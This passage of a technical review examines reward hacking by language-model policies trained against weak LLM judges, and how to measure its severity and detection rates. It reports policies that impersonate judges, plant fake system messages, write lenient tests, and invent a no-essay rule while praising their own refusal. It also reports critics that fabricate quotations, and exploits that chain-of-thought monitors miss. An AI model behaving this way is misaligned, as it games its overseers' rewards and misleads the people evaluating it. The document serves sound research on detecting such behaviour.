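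The design hardly tests judges weaker than their policies, which is the case the gap account is mainly about. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters paired with the 1.5B policy. It solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with 61% for the policy. It behaved much like the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, with an onset at step 18 and a plateau of 0.98. But when a judge already accepts nearly every wrong answer, a larger gap can hardly make things worse.

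The two accounts are also less distinct than they sound, because a judge's AUC depends on which policy's answers it scores. The 1.5B judge had an AUC of 0.74 on the smaller policy's answers but 0.68 on the larger one's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves a related theoretical result, that learning is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the starting policy's answers, even if it ranks them correctly. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor one for another.

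### A judge that the policy soon overtakes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a policy that does overtake its judge on hard competition mathematics. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

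Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Like Youden's J, it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one, and the two are closely related:

MCC = J × √(s(1 − s) / (a(1 − a)))

where s is the share of answers that are right and a the share that the judge accepts. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. If the policy then learns to get 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones accepted, the reward rises to 0.91 while the MCC falls to 0.23.

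The real runs followed this pattern. Reward kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. Training on gold labels reached 77.3%. Unlike Haosen Wang's small policies, this one developed blatant tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The two studies differ in policy, judge and task, so it isn't clear why one produced tricks and the other ordinary mistakes. But a detector that looks for tricks would do well on the policies that use them and badly on Wang's.

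### How debate made up for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues mainly aimed to help the judge through debate. The solver's model also plays a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and earns 1 minus the solver's reward. The judge reads the solution and the critique before it votes. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, recovering about 45% of the difference between the undefended judge and gold labels.

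They then weakened the same judge further by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. This is a cleaner way to vary judge strength than changing models, because the model family and stored knowledge stay the same, although it has only two levels here. The results are reported as curves and an ordering. Without a critic, the policy hacked the weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it more. With that rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy with a critic alone. Its MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate.

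The rebuttal probably helped because the critic had found ways to fool the weakened judge too. It made up quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the problem. If the judge accepts such claims, it rejects right answers, and the rebuttal lets the solver correct the claims. With the standard judge, the rebuttal did not help. This fits *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which studied debate without training and whose data suggest that debate helps when the critic can classify answers more accurately than the judge can alone.

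Part of the slower decline may come from the training setup. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate for stability, and only half of each batch (a third with a rebuttal) trained the solver's first answer. A policy that learns more slowly also hacks more slowly. Slower learning can't explain the higher peak in accuracy, but it makes the number of steps before the MCC falls a poor measure of how much debate helps.

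Debate also brought its own form of reward hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed when the critic had no word limit. The successful runs limited it to 50 to 150 words.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also become stronger by thinking for longer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained three policies against these Qwen3 judges on general requests.

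Every judge without reasoning eventually failed, giving its policy almost full marks while the policy's score from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, much as in the 2022 experiment, but it still fell with the 14B judge.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, since their policies scored better and better with the gold judge as well. This had little to do with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers:

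| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |

The amount of reasoning also affected the judge's strength, even at the same model size. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge, which used about 43, 200 and 982 reasoning tokens per answer. Their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and policies trained against judges that reasoned more scored higher with the gold judge.

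But the high scores came from reward hacking. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge refused, invented a rule that forbade writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The gold judge gave the outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against the strategy. The strategy also misled GPT-4.1, and the policy scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

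A likely reason is that the reasoning judges learned their reasoning from the gold judge and picked up its weaknesses too. A policy that exploited an error in the training judge would then often exploit one in the gold judge as well. On a severity scale based on that gold judge, the essay-refusing policy would rank among the best, and a detector that flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

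## Why can the same judge produce a flaw in one run and none in another?

A policy can learn a trick only if it happens to try the trick and the judge rewards it, so the judge's weakness only partly explains why a flaw appears. Lyu and colleagues trained three versions of one small model on hard mathematics problems against the same faulty judge. One version learned to exploit the judge, while the other two did not in 300 training steps. The three versions differed in how often they wrote the kinds of answer that the judge wrongly accepted.

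### Counting rewards before training

Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions into a number they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × wrongful acceptance rate for the pattern

They measure the share on the starting policy, before reinforcement learning begins, so exposure is the average number of rewards the pattern receives per step at the start.

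Each training step had 32 problems with eight answers each, or 256 answers. In 2.13% of its answers, or about 5.5 per step, one starting policy claimed special authority instead of solving the problem. The judge accepted 61% of these, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted answers per step. In another 0.59%, or 1.5 per step, the policy wrote an empty explanation of why its answer was correct. The judge accepted 90% of those, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claims of authority first, although the judge was more likely to accept the empty explanations.

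The table adds a second starting policy, trained against the same judge.

| Starting policy | Pattern | Share of answers | Wrongly accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Empty explanations | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Empty explanations | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Fake system messages | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

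The judge accepted empty explanations equally often in both runs, but only policy B wrote them often enough to exploit them first.

### Thirty-six runs with planted habits

On its own, the model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with patterns. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had already found that hacking examples making up about 1% of such data can be enough for reinforcement learning to bring the behaviour back.

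There were 14 patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish, fake system messages, planted verdicts and openings with no reasoning after them. The researchers divided them into three groups and rotated the groups through three seeding shares, a design known as a Latin square:

| Group | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five patterns | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Five other patterns | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
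| Remaining four | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each percentage applies to a single pattern. Every pattern takes each percentage once, so the design separates how common a pattern is from how easily it fools the judge.

The 24 core runs combined four judges, two sets of problems and three seeds. Nine more runs tested three other judges, and another three used a policy without planted patterns. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of these 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest wrongful acceptance rate in six of the 12 and the highest share of answers in two.

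A judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers did not predict how often the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge from the opening example scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in only one of three.

In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. This threshold is the lowest exposure among the patterns the policy did exploit, so it would mean little without a further test. Lyu and colleagues applied it to the nine runs with new judges, and it correctly classified eight of them as exploited or unexploited.

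Onset came roughly in inverse proportion to exposure:

onset step ≈ 280 / exposure

Doubling the exposure thus halves the wait, from about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 to about 70 at 4. At an exposure of 1 the wait would last nearly the whole 300-step run, so the limit of 1.92 might well be lower in a longer run.

Exposure predicts which pattern will appear first more reliably than when it will appear. Six later runs, including the two in the table, started from policies with only two planted patterns. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in all six, but onset came at 62 to 73% of the predicted step. Exposure also doesn't predict whether the first pattern will last. In three of the six runs, the other pattern, whose starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5, later took over. Once most answers in a group use one accepted trick, a different trick beats the group average only if the judge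 accepts it even more often.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The hard set contained problems that the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set contained problems it solved five to seven times. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run on the hard set, and no pair showed the reverse. Even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread on the easy set.

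Much of the difference comes from GRPO, which gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when few answers in its group are rewarded. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones. A rewarded answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

To spread, a pattern must also be accepted more often than the policy's average answer. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is far above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training would make it rarer. In one run the researchers blocked the leading pattern, and exposure then pointed to fake system messages. The judge accepted those 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for the policy's answers overall, and they never spread.

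The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Even so, a researcher who trains on easy questions could weaken a judge severely and still get a sound policy.

### What p = 0.056 allows

Lyu and colleagues also tested directly whether a larger seeding share makes exploitation more likely. Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at each share in the core runs, the policy exploited none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. If the seeding share made no difference, a result at least this uneven would occur with a probability of 0.056, just above the customary significance threshold of 0.05.

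The result fits a dose response but does not establish one, and the test was too weak for this to count as evidence against one. All nine cases involved the same four patterns, which limited the test statistic to a maximum of 26. It was 25, and even 26 would have lowered the probability only to 0.017. Two cases and seven cases are also far too few to show the shape of a curve.

In this test, the researchers varied the policy's habits and left each judge unchanged. The runs with two planted patterns are better evidence that both factors matter, because in each run either the acceptance rate or the share of answers predicted the wrong pattern.

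### Chance and training settings

Runs can diverge even when the judge, task and settings are the same. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication with a judge that accepted one particular wrong answer to all 64 questions. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the share after training ranged from 2% to 56%, falling in five runs and rising in five.

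Li and colleagues then had the judge accept a different wrong answer on each question, which left its error rate unchanged. The average fell to 2.5%, from 16% when the judge accepted the same wrong answer on every question. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so when the judge rejects an answer on one question, the network becomes less likely to give that answer on the others too. Training doesn't correct an error in this way if the judge repeats it across questions.

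Training settings also matter for larger models. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 runs on programming problems, most of them in a setting where the policy could earn full reward by writing its own lenient tests. Sampling more answers per question made onset earlier, as the exposure formula implies. But a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. Exposure therefore seems better for ranking patterns within one policy than for comparing different policies or training recipes, and the odds-ratio account of onset may have the same limitation.

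The difference between runs sometimes depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses. With the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, one of Haosen Wang's four runs reached a fooled fraction of 0.5, at step 119, and the other three never did. But the average plateau was 0.37, so a modest difference determined which run counted as fooled.

### Dose is not severity

The judge's dose is therefore a poor horizontal axis for a detection curve. If only one of three policies trained at a given dose exploits its judge, a perfect detector flags that one and passes the other two, so its detection rate at that dose is 33% even though it made no mistakes.

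The dose is still worth recording because the researcher sets it, whereas severity is an outcome. Two policies with equal severity may differ in other ways that affect the detector, such as how long they trained or which trick they found. Assigning doses at random helps show that the judge caused the flaw, and severity measures how much of the flaw there is to detect.

### Four ways to measure severity

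Researchers use at least four measures of severity, which can rank the same policies differently. Suppose a control answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the weakened judge accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. Policy A adds the phrase to every answer and otherwise works as before. Policy B answers 400 randomly chosen questions with only the phrase. Policy C never uses the phrase, but because of a blind spot it has learned to refuse all 20 questions on one subject, all of which the control answers correctly.

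| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting outputs (wrong, but accepted for the phrase) | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Judged score minus true score | 25 points | 40 points | 0 points |
| Loss of true accuracy | 0 points | 30 points | 2 points |
| Loss of known answers in the worst category | 0% | about 40% | 100% |

Policy C looks flawless on the top two measures but is the worst of the three policies on the last. Policy A has an obvious flaw that does not reduce its accuracy.

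The share of exploiting outputs is the most direct measure of a known trick, but it depends on what the researcher counts. Lyu and colleagues count only wrong answers. Deng and colleagues also count working code if the policy tampered with the tests, and by that rule policy A would score 100%. The share also depends on the test questions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models hacked more as tasks became harder, while *Countdown-Code* found lower rates on a harder set of programming problems. Comparisons between policies therefore need to use the same questions. The measure also misses flaws that involve no recognisable trick, such as the fluent wrong answers in Haosen Wang's runs.

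The gap between judged and true score can be measured without a list of tricks, so it did register those answers. When the larger policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of accepted answers rose from 69 to 90% while accuracy fell from 61 to 59%. The gap grew by 23 points, only two of which came from lost accuracy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the gap also depends on the judge's scale. A judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high has a gap of 0.1, but it ranks answers perfectly and does no harm in training. Wahi suggests subtracting the gap measured before training. That removes a constant error, but it doesn't make scores on different scales comparable. In CHERRL, for example, doubling the bonus doubles the gap even if the policy's answers stay the same.

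Loss of accuracy is closest to what a user would care about, but the result depends on the test. CHERRL's self-praising policy scored 9.6 points below its control on a test of instruction following. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, it scored higher than the control, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

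Loss within one category can be large even when all the other measures look good. In one of Yue and Vance's settings, a judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and the Llama policy earned about as much true reward as it did under a more lenient version of that judge. Yet the policy refused to give 42% of the capitals of former states that it had known. The drawback of measuring loss by category is that someone has to choose the category, and a search through hundreds of small ones will always turn up a few bad results by chance.

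The main axis should depend on which weakness was planted. The share of outputs that exploit the weakness suits a judge that rewards a particular phrase, while loss within the affected category suits a judge with a blind spot. Reporting the loss of accuracy beside either measure shows whether the detector is catching harmful flaws or harmless habits.

### Keeping the detector out of the measurement

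However severity is measured, the measurement must not rely on the detector being tested. Suppose 40 of 100 answers exploit the judge, and a detector that reads the policy's reasoning flags only the ten in which the policy mentions the exploit. If the researcher also uses this detector to measure severity, the result is a severity of 10% and a miss rate of zero. An independent count gives a severity of 40% and a miss rate of 75%. If the policy then kept exploiting the judge but stopped mentioning it, the first method would give a severity of zero, as if the flaw had disappeared.

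Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, measured severity separately from detection. In one of their tasks, half the questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and training rewarded the policy for giving it. Severity was the share of hinted questions on which the policy gave the hinted answer, regardless of its reasoning, while the detector read only the reasoning.

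In another task, which rewarded agreement with trusting users' delusions, replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 as the detector would raise the share of hacks caught among the policies that hacked most from 45% to an estimated 75%. A severity scale based on the detector would then show a large increase, even though the policies were no worse.

Using a different program for each job is not always enough, because two language models may overlook the same things. For example, the essay-refusing policy fooled both its training judge and the gold judge. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 for both detection and most of their severity measurements, with different instructions for each, so the two may share some errors. As a check, two people labeled 120 items each, and the models agreed with them on 88% of the labels. Lyu and colleagues could use fixed rules for their patterns, which matched human labels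 on all 150 answers in a blind check.

### Checkpoints or separate runs

A researcher can get policies with flaws of different severity by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at successive steps of one run, or by training a separate policy at each dose. Saving checkpoints takes far less compute. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, one run with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours. At that rate, five runs at each of five doses would take about 1,225 GPU-hours, while a single run could supply 25 checkpoints in about 49 GPU-hours.

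But those 25 checkpoints share one history. If the run happened to find a trick that the detector recognises easily, the detector will do well at every severity, and another run might have found a different trick. Biddulph and Carroll, who plotted detection against hacking rate with checkpoints from three runs per setting, warn that such points may be correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters:

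effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of checkpoints, m the number from each run and ρ the correlation between checkpoints of the same run. Thirty checkpoints from three runs, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth 30/8.2, or fewer than four independent policies.

Later checkpoints have a stronger flaw, but their answers may also have changed in length or style with more training, and the detector may be reacting to those changes. Comparing each checkpoint with one from a control run at the same step helps separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of training time.

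A later checkpoint is also not always worse. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested checkpoints of an OLMo model from training that rewarded hacking, using coding tasks with a nudge to switch software libraries. The share of runs in which the model switched fell from 41% to 22% over training, so the last checkpoint was the least affected on this measure. Checkpoints can also leave gaps in the range of hacking rates. In the task about delusions, Biddulph and Carroll had no checkpoint with a hacking rate below 20%, where an early warning would be most useful.

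Separate runs avoid the shared history, but one run per dose is too few. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a policy's behaviour depended on its reasoning after training with two different rewards, three runs each. One reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With a single run of each, either reward could have had the higher score. Five runs still leave considerable doubt. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same recipe, the average error was 24%.

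A workable compromise is to train several runs at each dose and save a few checkpoints from each, chosen to cover the range of severity. The run must still be the unit of analysis. Lyu and colleagues calculated their margins of error this way, resampling whole runs instead of treating the 14 patterns within a run as independent.

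## How are a detection threshold and a miss rate read from the curve?

A researcher reads the detection threshold and the miss rate from a curve fitted to the detector's results on policies of known severity. The researcher first sets the false-alarm rate on policies trained against the clean judge, then runs the detector on several policies at each severity and fits the curve. Finally, the researcher finds the severities at which detection reaches 50% and 90%, and reports the miss rate at every severity level. Most of the methods come from fields that have tested detectors for decades, such as the study of human perception, analytical chemistry and the inspection of aircraft parts for cracks.

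### Fixing the false-alarm rate

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, a NASA guide to crack inspection, that an inspector who calls every site a flaw reaches 100% detection. A fair comparison of two detectors therefore holds the false-alarm rate equal.

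Most detectors return a score, and the researcher chooses the score above which it counts as an alarm. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the researcher runs the detector on the controls and sets the threshold so that only 5% of them score above it. The researcher should then check that rate on a second set of controls, because a threshold fitted to one set may do worse on another. The same threshold is then used for every flawed policy.

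The false-alarm rate is uncertain when there are few controls. If 3 of 60 controls set off the alarm, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which Koshti (2019) also uses for false alarms in crack inspection, runs from about 1% to 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 controls with no alarms, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on testing crack detectors, recommends at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones. Experiments with weakened judges have mostly had one to six runs per setting, so few of them could precisely estimate a false-alarm rate for whole policies.

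### The psychometric function

Psychologists who study perception show people faint signals of different strengths and plot how often they notice them. The curve they fit is the psychometric function, and it suits detectors just as well:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

Here ψ is the probability that the detector flags a policy of severity x, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. One common choice for F is

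F(x) = 1 / (1 + (m/x)ᵏ)

The function has four parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning for a detector |
|---|---|
| Floor, γ | Share of policies it flags when there is no flaw, which is the false-alarm rate |
| Ceiling, 1 − λ | Share it flags when the flaw is as severe as can be |
| Midpoint, m | Severity at which detection is halfway between floor and ceiling |
| Slope, k | How sharply detection rises around the midpoint |

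The researcher can measure the floor on the controls and doesn't need to estimate it from the flawed policies. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* does the same, with the response rate on trials without stimulation as the floor. Leaving the floor out makes a detector that raises many false alarms look sensitive. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked vision models whether they could see a pattern at varying contrast, and set the threshold at the contrast where 50% of answers were "yes". Their curve has no floor, so it must pass through zero at zero contrast. A model that often says "yes" to a blank image would get a threshold that is too low. The results also shifted with the wording of the question. The prompt of a language-model detector is thus part of the detector, and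 a threshold measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

The slope k determines how wide the range of unreliable detection is. Severity must grow by a factor of 9^(1/k) to go from halfway up the curve to 90% of the way up, which is a factor of 3 if k is 2 and 9 if k is 1.

The ceiling matters most for safety. A ceiling below 100% means the detector misses some flaws however severe they are. Suppose a quarter of the policies learn a trick that never shows up in their written reasoning, and the detector reads only that reasoning. It will flag those policies no more often than it flags controls. With a 5% false-alarm rate, detection levels off at about 76% and doesn't reach 90% at any severity.

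Fixing the ceiling at 100% can also distort the rest of the curve. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) gives an example with six levels of signal strength and 50 trials at each. At the strongest level, the observer gets one trial wrong, perhaps because of a blink. If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, that single error cuts the estimated slope by almost half, from 1.05 to 0.56, and moves the midpoint from 1.45 to 2.20. If the ceiling can vary, the estimates hardly change.

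Wichmann and Hill let λ vary only between 0 and 0.06, since a person who misses more than 6% of obvious signals probably isn't paying attention. That limit is too low for a detector, where a λ of 0.25 would be one of the main findings. But misses at the strongest level tested don't prove a ceiling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that such misses can also occur when the range of signals is too narrow. To establish a ceiling, a researcher needs to test at least two high severities and find that detection doesn't rise between them.

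### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has policies whose flaw appears in 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20% of their outputs, with 20 separately trained policies at each level. The detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it flags 2, 4, 10, 16 and 19 of the 20 policies at the respective levels.

| Severity | Flagged out of 20 | Fitted curve | Miss rate | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
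| 1% | 2 | 1.8 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 2% | 4 | 3.8 | 80% | 56–94% |
| 5% | 10 | 10.5 | 50% | 27–73% |
| 10% | 16 | 16.0 | 20% | 6–44% |
| 20% | 19 | 18.8 | 5% | 0–25% |

With the floor at 5% and the ceiling at 100%, the best-fitting curve (the one that makes these counts most probable) has a midpoint of 5.0% and a slope of 1.93. To find the severity at which detection reaches some probability P, the researcher turns the function round:

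F = (P − γ) / (1 − γ − λ), and then x = m × (F / (1 − F))^(1/k)

For P = 0.5, F is 0.474 and x is 4.7%. For P = 0.9, F is 0.895 and x is 15.2%. The detection threshold is therefore about 5% at the 50% standard and about 15% at the 90% standard. The 50% point differs slightly from the midpoint, where P is 52.5%, halfway between the floor of 5% and the ceiling of 100%.

The fitted counts are all within half a policy of the actual counts. If the curve were exactly right, chance would produce a match this close only about 1% of the time. It happens here because the numbers were invented to be tidy. Wichmann and Hill note that psychologists publish fits this close more often than they should, and that dropping awkward data points may be one cause. A fit that is too poor suggests that the curve has the wrong shape or that the tests weren't independent. When there are so few data, Wichmann and Hill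 recommend judging the fit by generating many sets of simulated results from the fitted curve and checking how often they miss it by at least as much as the original results do.

The thresholds are uncertain even though the curve fits the data well. The 95% interval for the 50% point runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%. The 90% point is harder to estimate because it lies on the flatter part of the curve and depends on the ceiling. A ceiling of 95% instead of 100% fits the data almost as well, but it moves the 90% point from 15.2% to about 17.6% and hardly changes the 50% point.

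If the researcher had tested only the 20 policies at the highest level, they would have measured a miss rate of 5%. They would not have learned that the detector misses half the policies that show the flaw in 5% of their outputs, and 90% of those that show it in 1%. A much better detector, with its 50% point at 1%, could easily have flagged the same 19 of 20.

A threshold should also lie within the range of the data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, fitted such curves to language models that had to decide whether using a tool would help. In 9 of the 21 models whose 50% point they could estimate well, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so only the fitted curve crossed it. Dong and colleagues therefore use these points only to rank the models and to see which side of the boundary they fall on. The models also responded in a step, because their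 answers depended on whether the tool would help or harm but not on by how much. A smooth curve fitted to a step still has a slope and a midpoint, which is a good reason to plot the raw shares next to the fit.

### Sensitivity and willingness to raise an alarm

A detector can catch more flaws because it separates flawed policies from clean ones better, or because it raises the alarm more readily. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and perception, keeps these apart. It assumes that clean and flawed cases each produce a bell-shaped spread of scores and that the detector raises the alarm above some threshold. If H is the detection rate and FA the false-alarm rate, then

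d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The sensitivity, d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the alarm threshold relative to the point midway between them. A positive c means a reluctant detector.

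Suppose detector A flags 50% of the policies at the 5% severity level and 5% of the controls, while detector B flags 80% of the same policies and 21% of the controls. Both have a d′ of about 1.65, although B seems far better if one looks only at the flawed policies. A's criterion is 0.82 and B's is about 0, so lowering A's alarm threshold would give it B's rates. Dong and colleagues similarly found two models with nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, in a test of when to call a tool, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

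In a graded test, the criterion c changes with severity even when the alarm threshold stays fixed. In the worked example, d′ rises from 0.36 at the lowest severity to 3.29 at the highest, and c falls from 1.46 to 0. This happens because the midpoint between clean and flawed scores moves up as the flaw grows, not because the detector becomes less cautious. Comparing c between detectors therefore only makes sense at the same severity.

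The formulas also assume that clean and flawed scores are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three language models, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the score for telling right answers from wrong ones. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. Cacioli uses dₐ, a version of d′ that allows for this. Its standard form is

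dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

where s is the spread of the noise scores divided by the spread of the signal scores. Flawed policies may well vary more than clean ones, since they can learn different tricks. If s were 0.6, detector A would have a dₐ of only 1.20 and detector B 1.61, so B would be the better detector after all. One pair of rates isn't enough to tell which is true. The researcher has to vary the alarm threshold and see how H and FA change together.

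When the detector flags all the policies or none, z is infinite. The usual fix, which Cacioli also applies, is to add half a case to the hits and one case to the total. Flagging 20 of 20 then counts as 20.5 of 21, or 97.6%.

### The limit of detection

Chemists also disagreed about what "detectable" meant. In 1968 Lloyd Currie applied eight published methods for calculating a detection limit to the same measurement of radioactivity. The resulting limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of that work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

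Currie separated two levels that people had been mixing up. Both depend on σ, the standard deviation of measurements on a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance. The critical level is the reading above which the chemist declares that something is there. The detection limit is the true amount that will produce such a reading reliably. With a 5% risk of each kind of error and a blank whose average is well known,

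critical level = 1.64σ

detection limit = 3.29σ

The policies trained on the clean judge serve as the blanks in a detector test. The critical level corresponds to the alarm threshold, and the detection limit corresponds to a severity. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters because a flaw whose average score equals the critical level sets off the alarm only half the time. In the worked example, the policies at 20% severity match Currie's standard, with 5% false alarms, 5% misses and a d′ of 3.29.

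The factors are larger if the chemist compares each sample with a single blank instead of a precisely known average. The blank's error then adds to the sample's, and the factors become 2.33 and 4.65. The same happens when a researcher trains one control for each flawed policy and compares their scores. If both scores are equally noisy, the flaw has to be about 41% stronger before the detector finds it reliably.

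Currie's third level, 10σ, is the smallest amount that a chemist can measure to within about 10%. A detector can therefore show that a policy is flawed even when the flaw is much too small for anyone to judge its size from the score.

### Flagging an output and flagging a policy

So far the detector has passed judgment on whole policies, but many detectors judge single outputs.

Take a policy with a flaw in 1% of its outputs. The detector catches 80% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Its alarm rate on this policy is

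0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575

A clean policy has an alarm rate of 5%, so the flaw raises the alarm rate by only three quarters of a percentage point. Only about one in seven of the outputs the detector flags is flawed.

To tell whether the policy is flawed, the researcher can count alarms over many outputs and test whether there are too many. In a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the number of outputs needed is

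n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the alarm rate of a clean policy and p₁ that of the flawed one. For rates of 5% and 5.75%, this gives about 7,700 outputs. A clean policy would produce about 385 alarms among them and the flawed one about 443, and the researcher would call the policy flawed above roughly 416. The number falls steeply as the flaw becomes more common:

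| Flawed outputs | Alarm rate | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 7,700 |
| 2% | 6.5% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 8.75% | 370 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 110 |
| 20% | 20% | 34 |

These figures assume the researcher knows the clean alarm rate exactly. If the researcher has to estimate it from an equal number of outputs by a control policy, detecting the 1% flaw takes about 15,500 outputs from each policy.

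For a verdict on the policy, a low false-alarm rate on outputs can matter more than a low miss rate. Suppose that raising the threshold cuts the detector's false alarms from 5% to 0.5% but doubles the share of flawed outputs it misses, from 20% to 40%. Detecting the 1% flaw then takes about 1,800 outputs instead of 7,700.

Flagging a policy after a single alarm doesn't work with a detector like this. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per output, a clean policy has a 99.4% chance of at least one alarm in 100 outputs.

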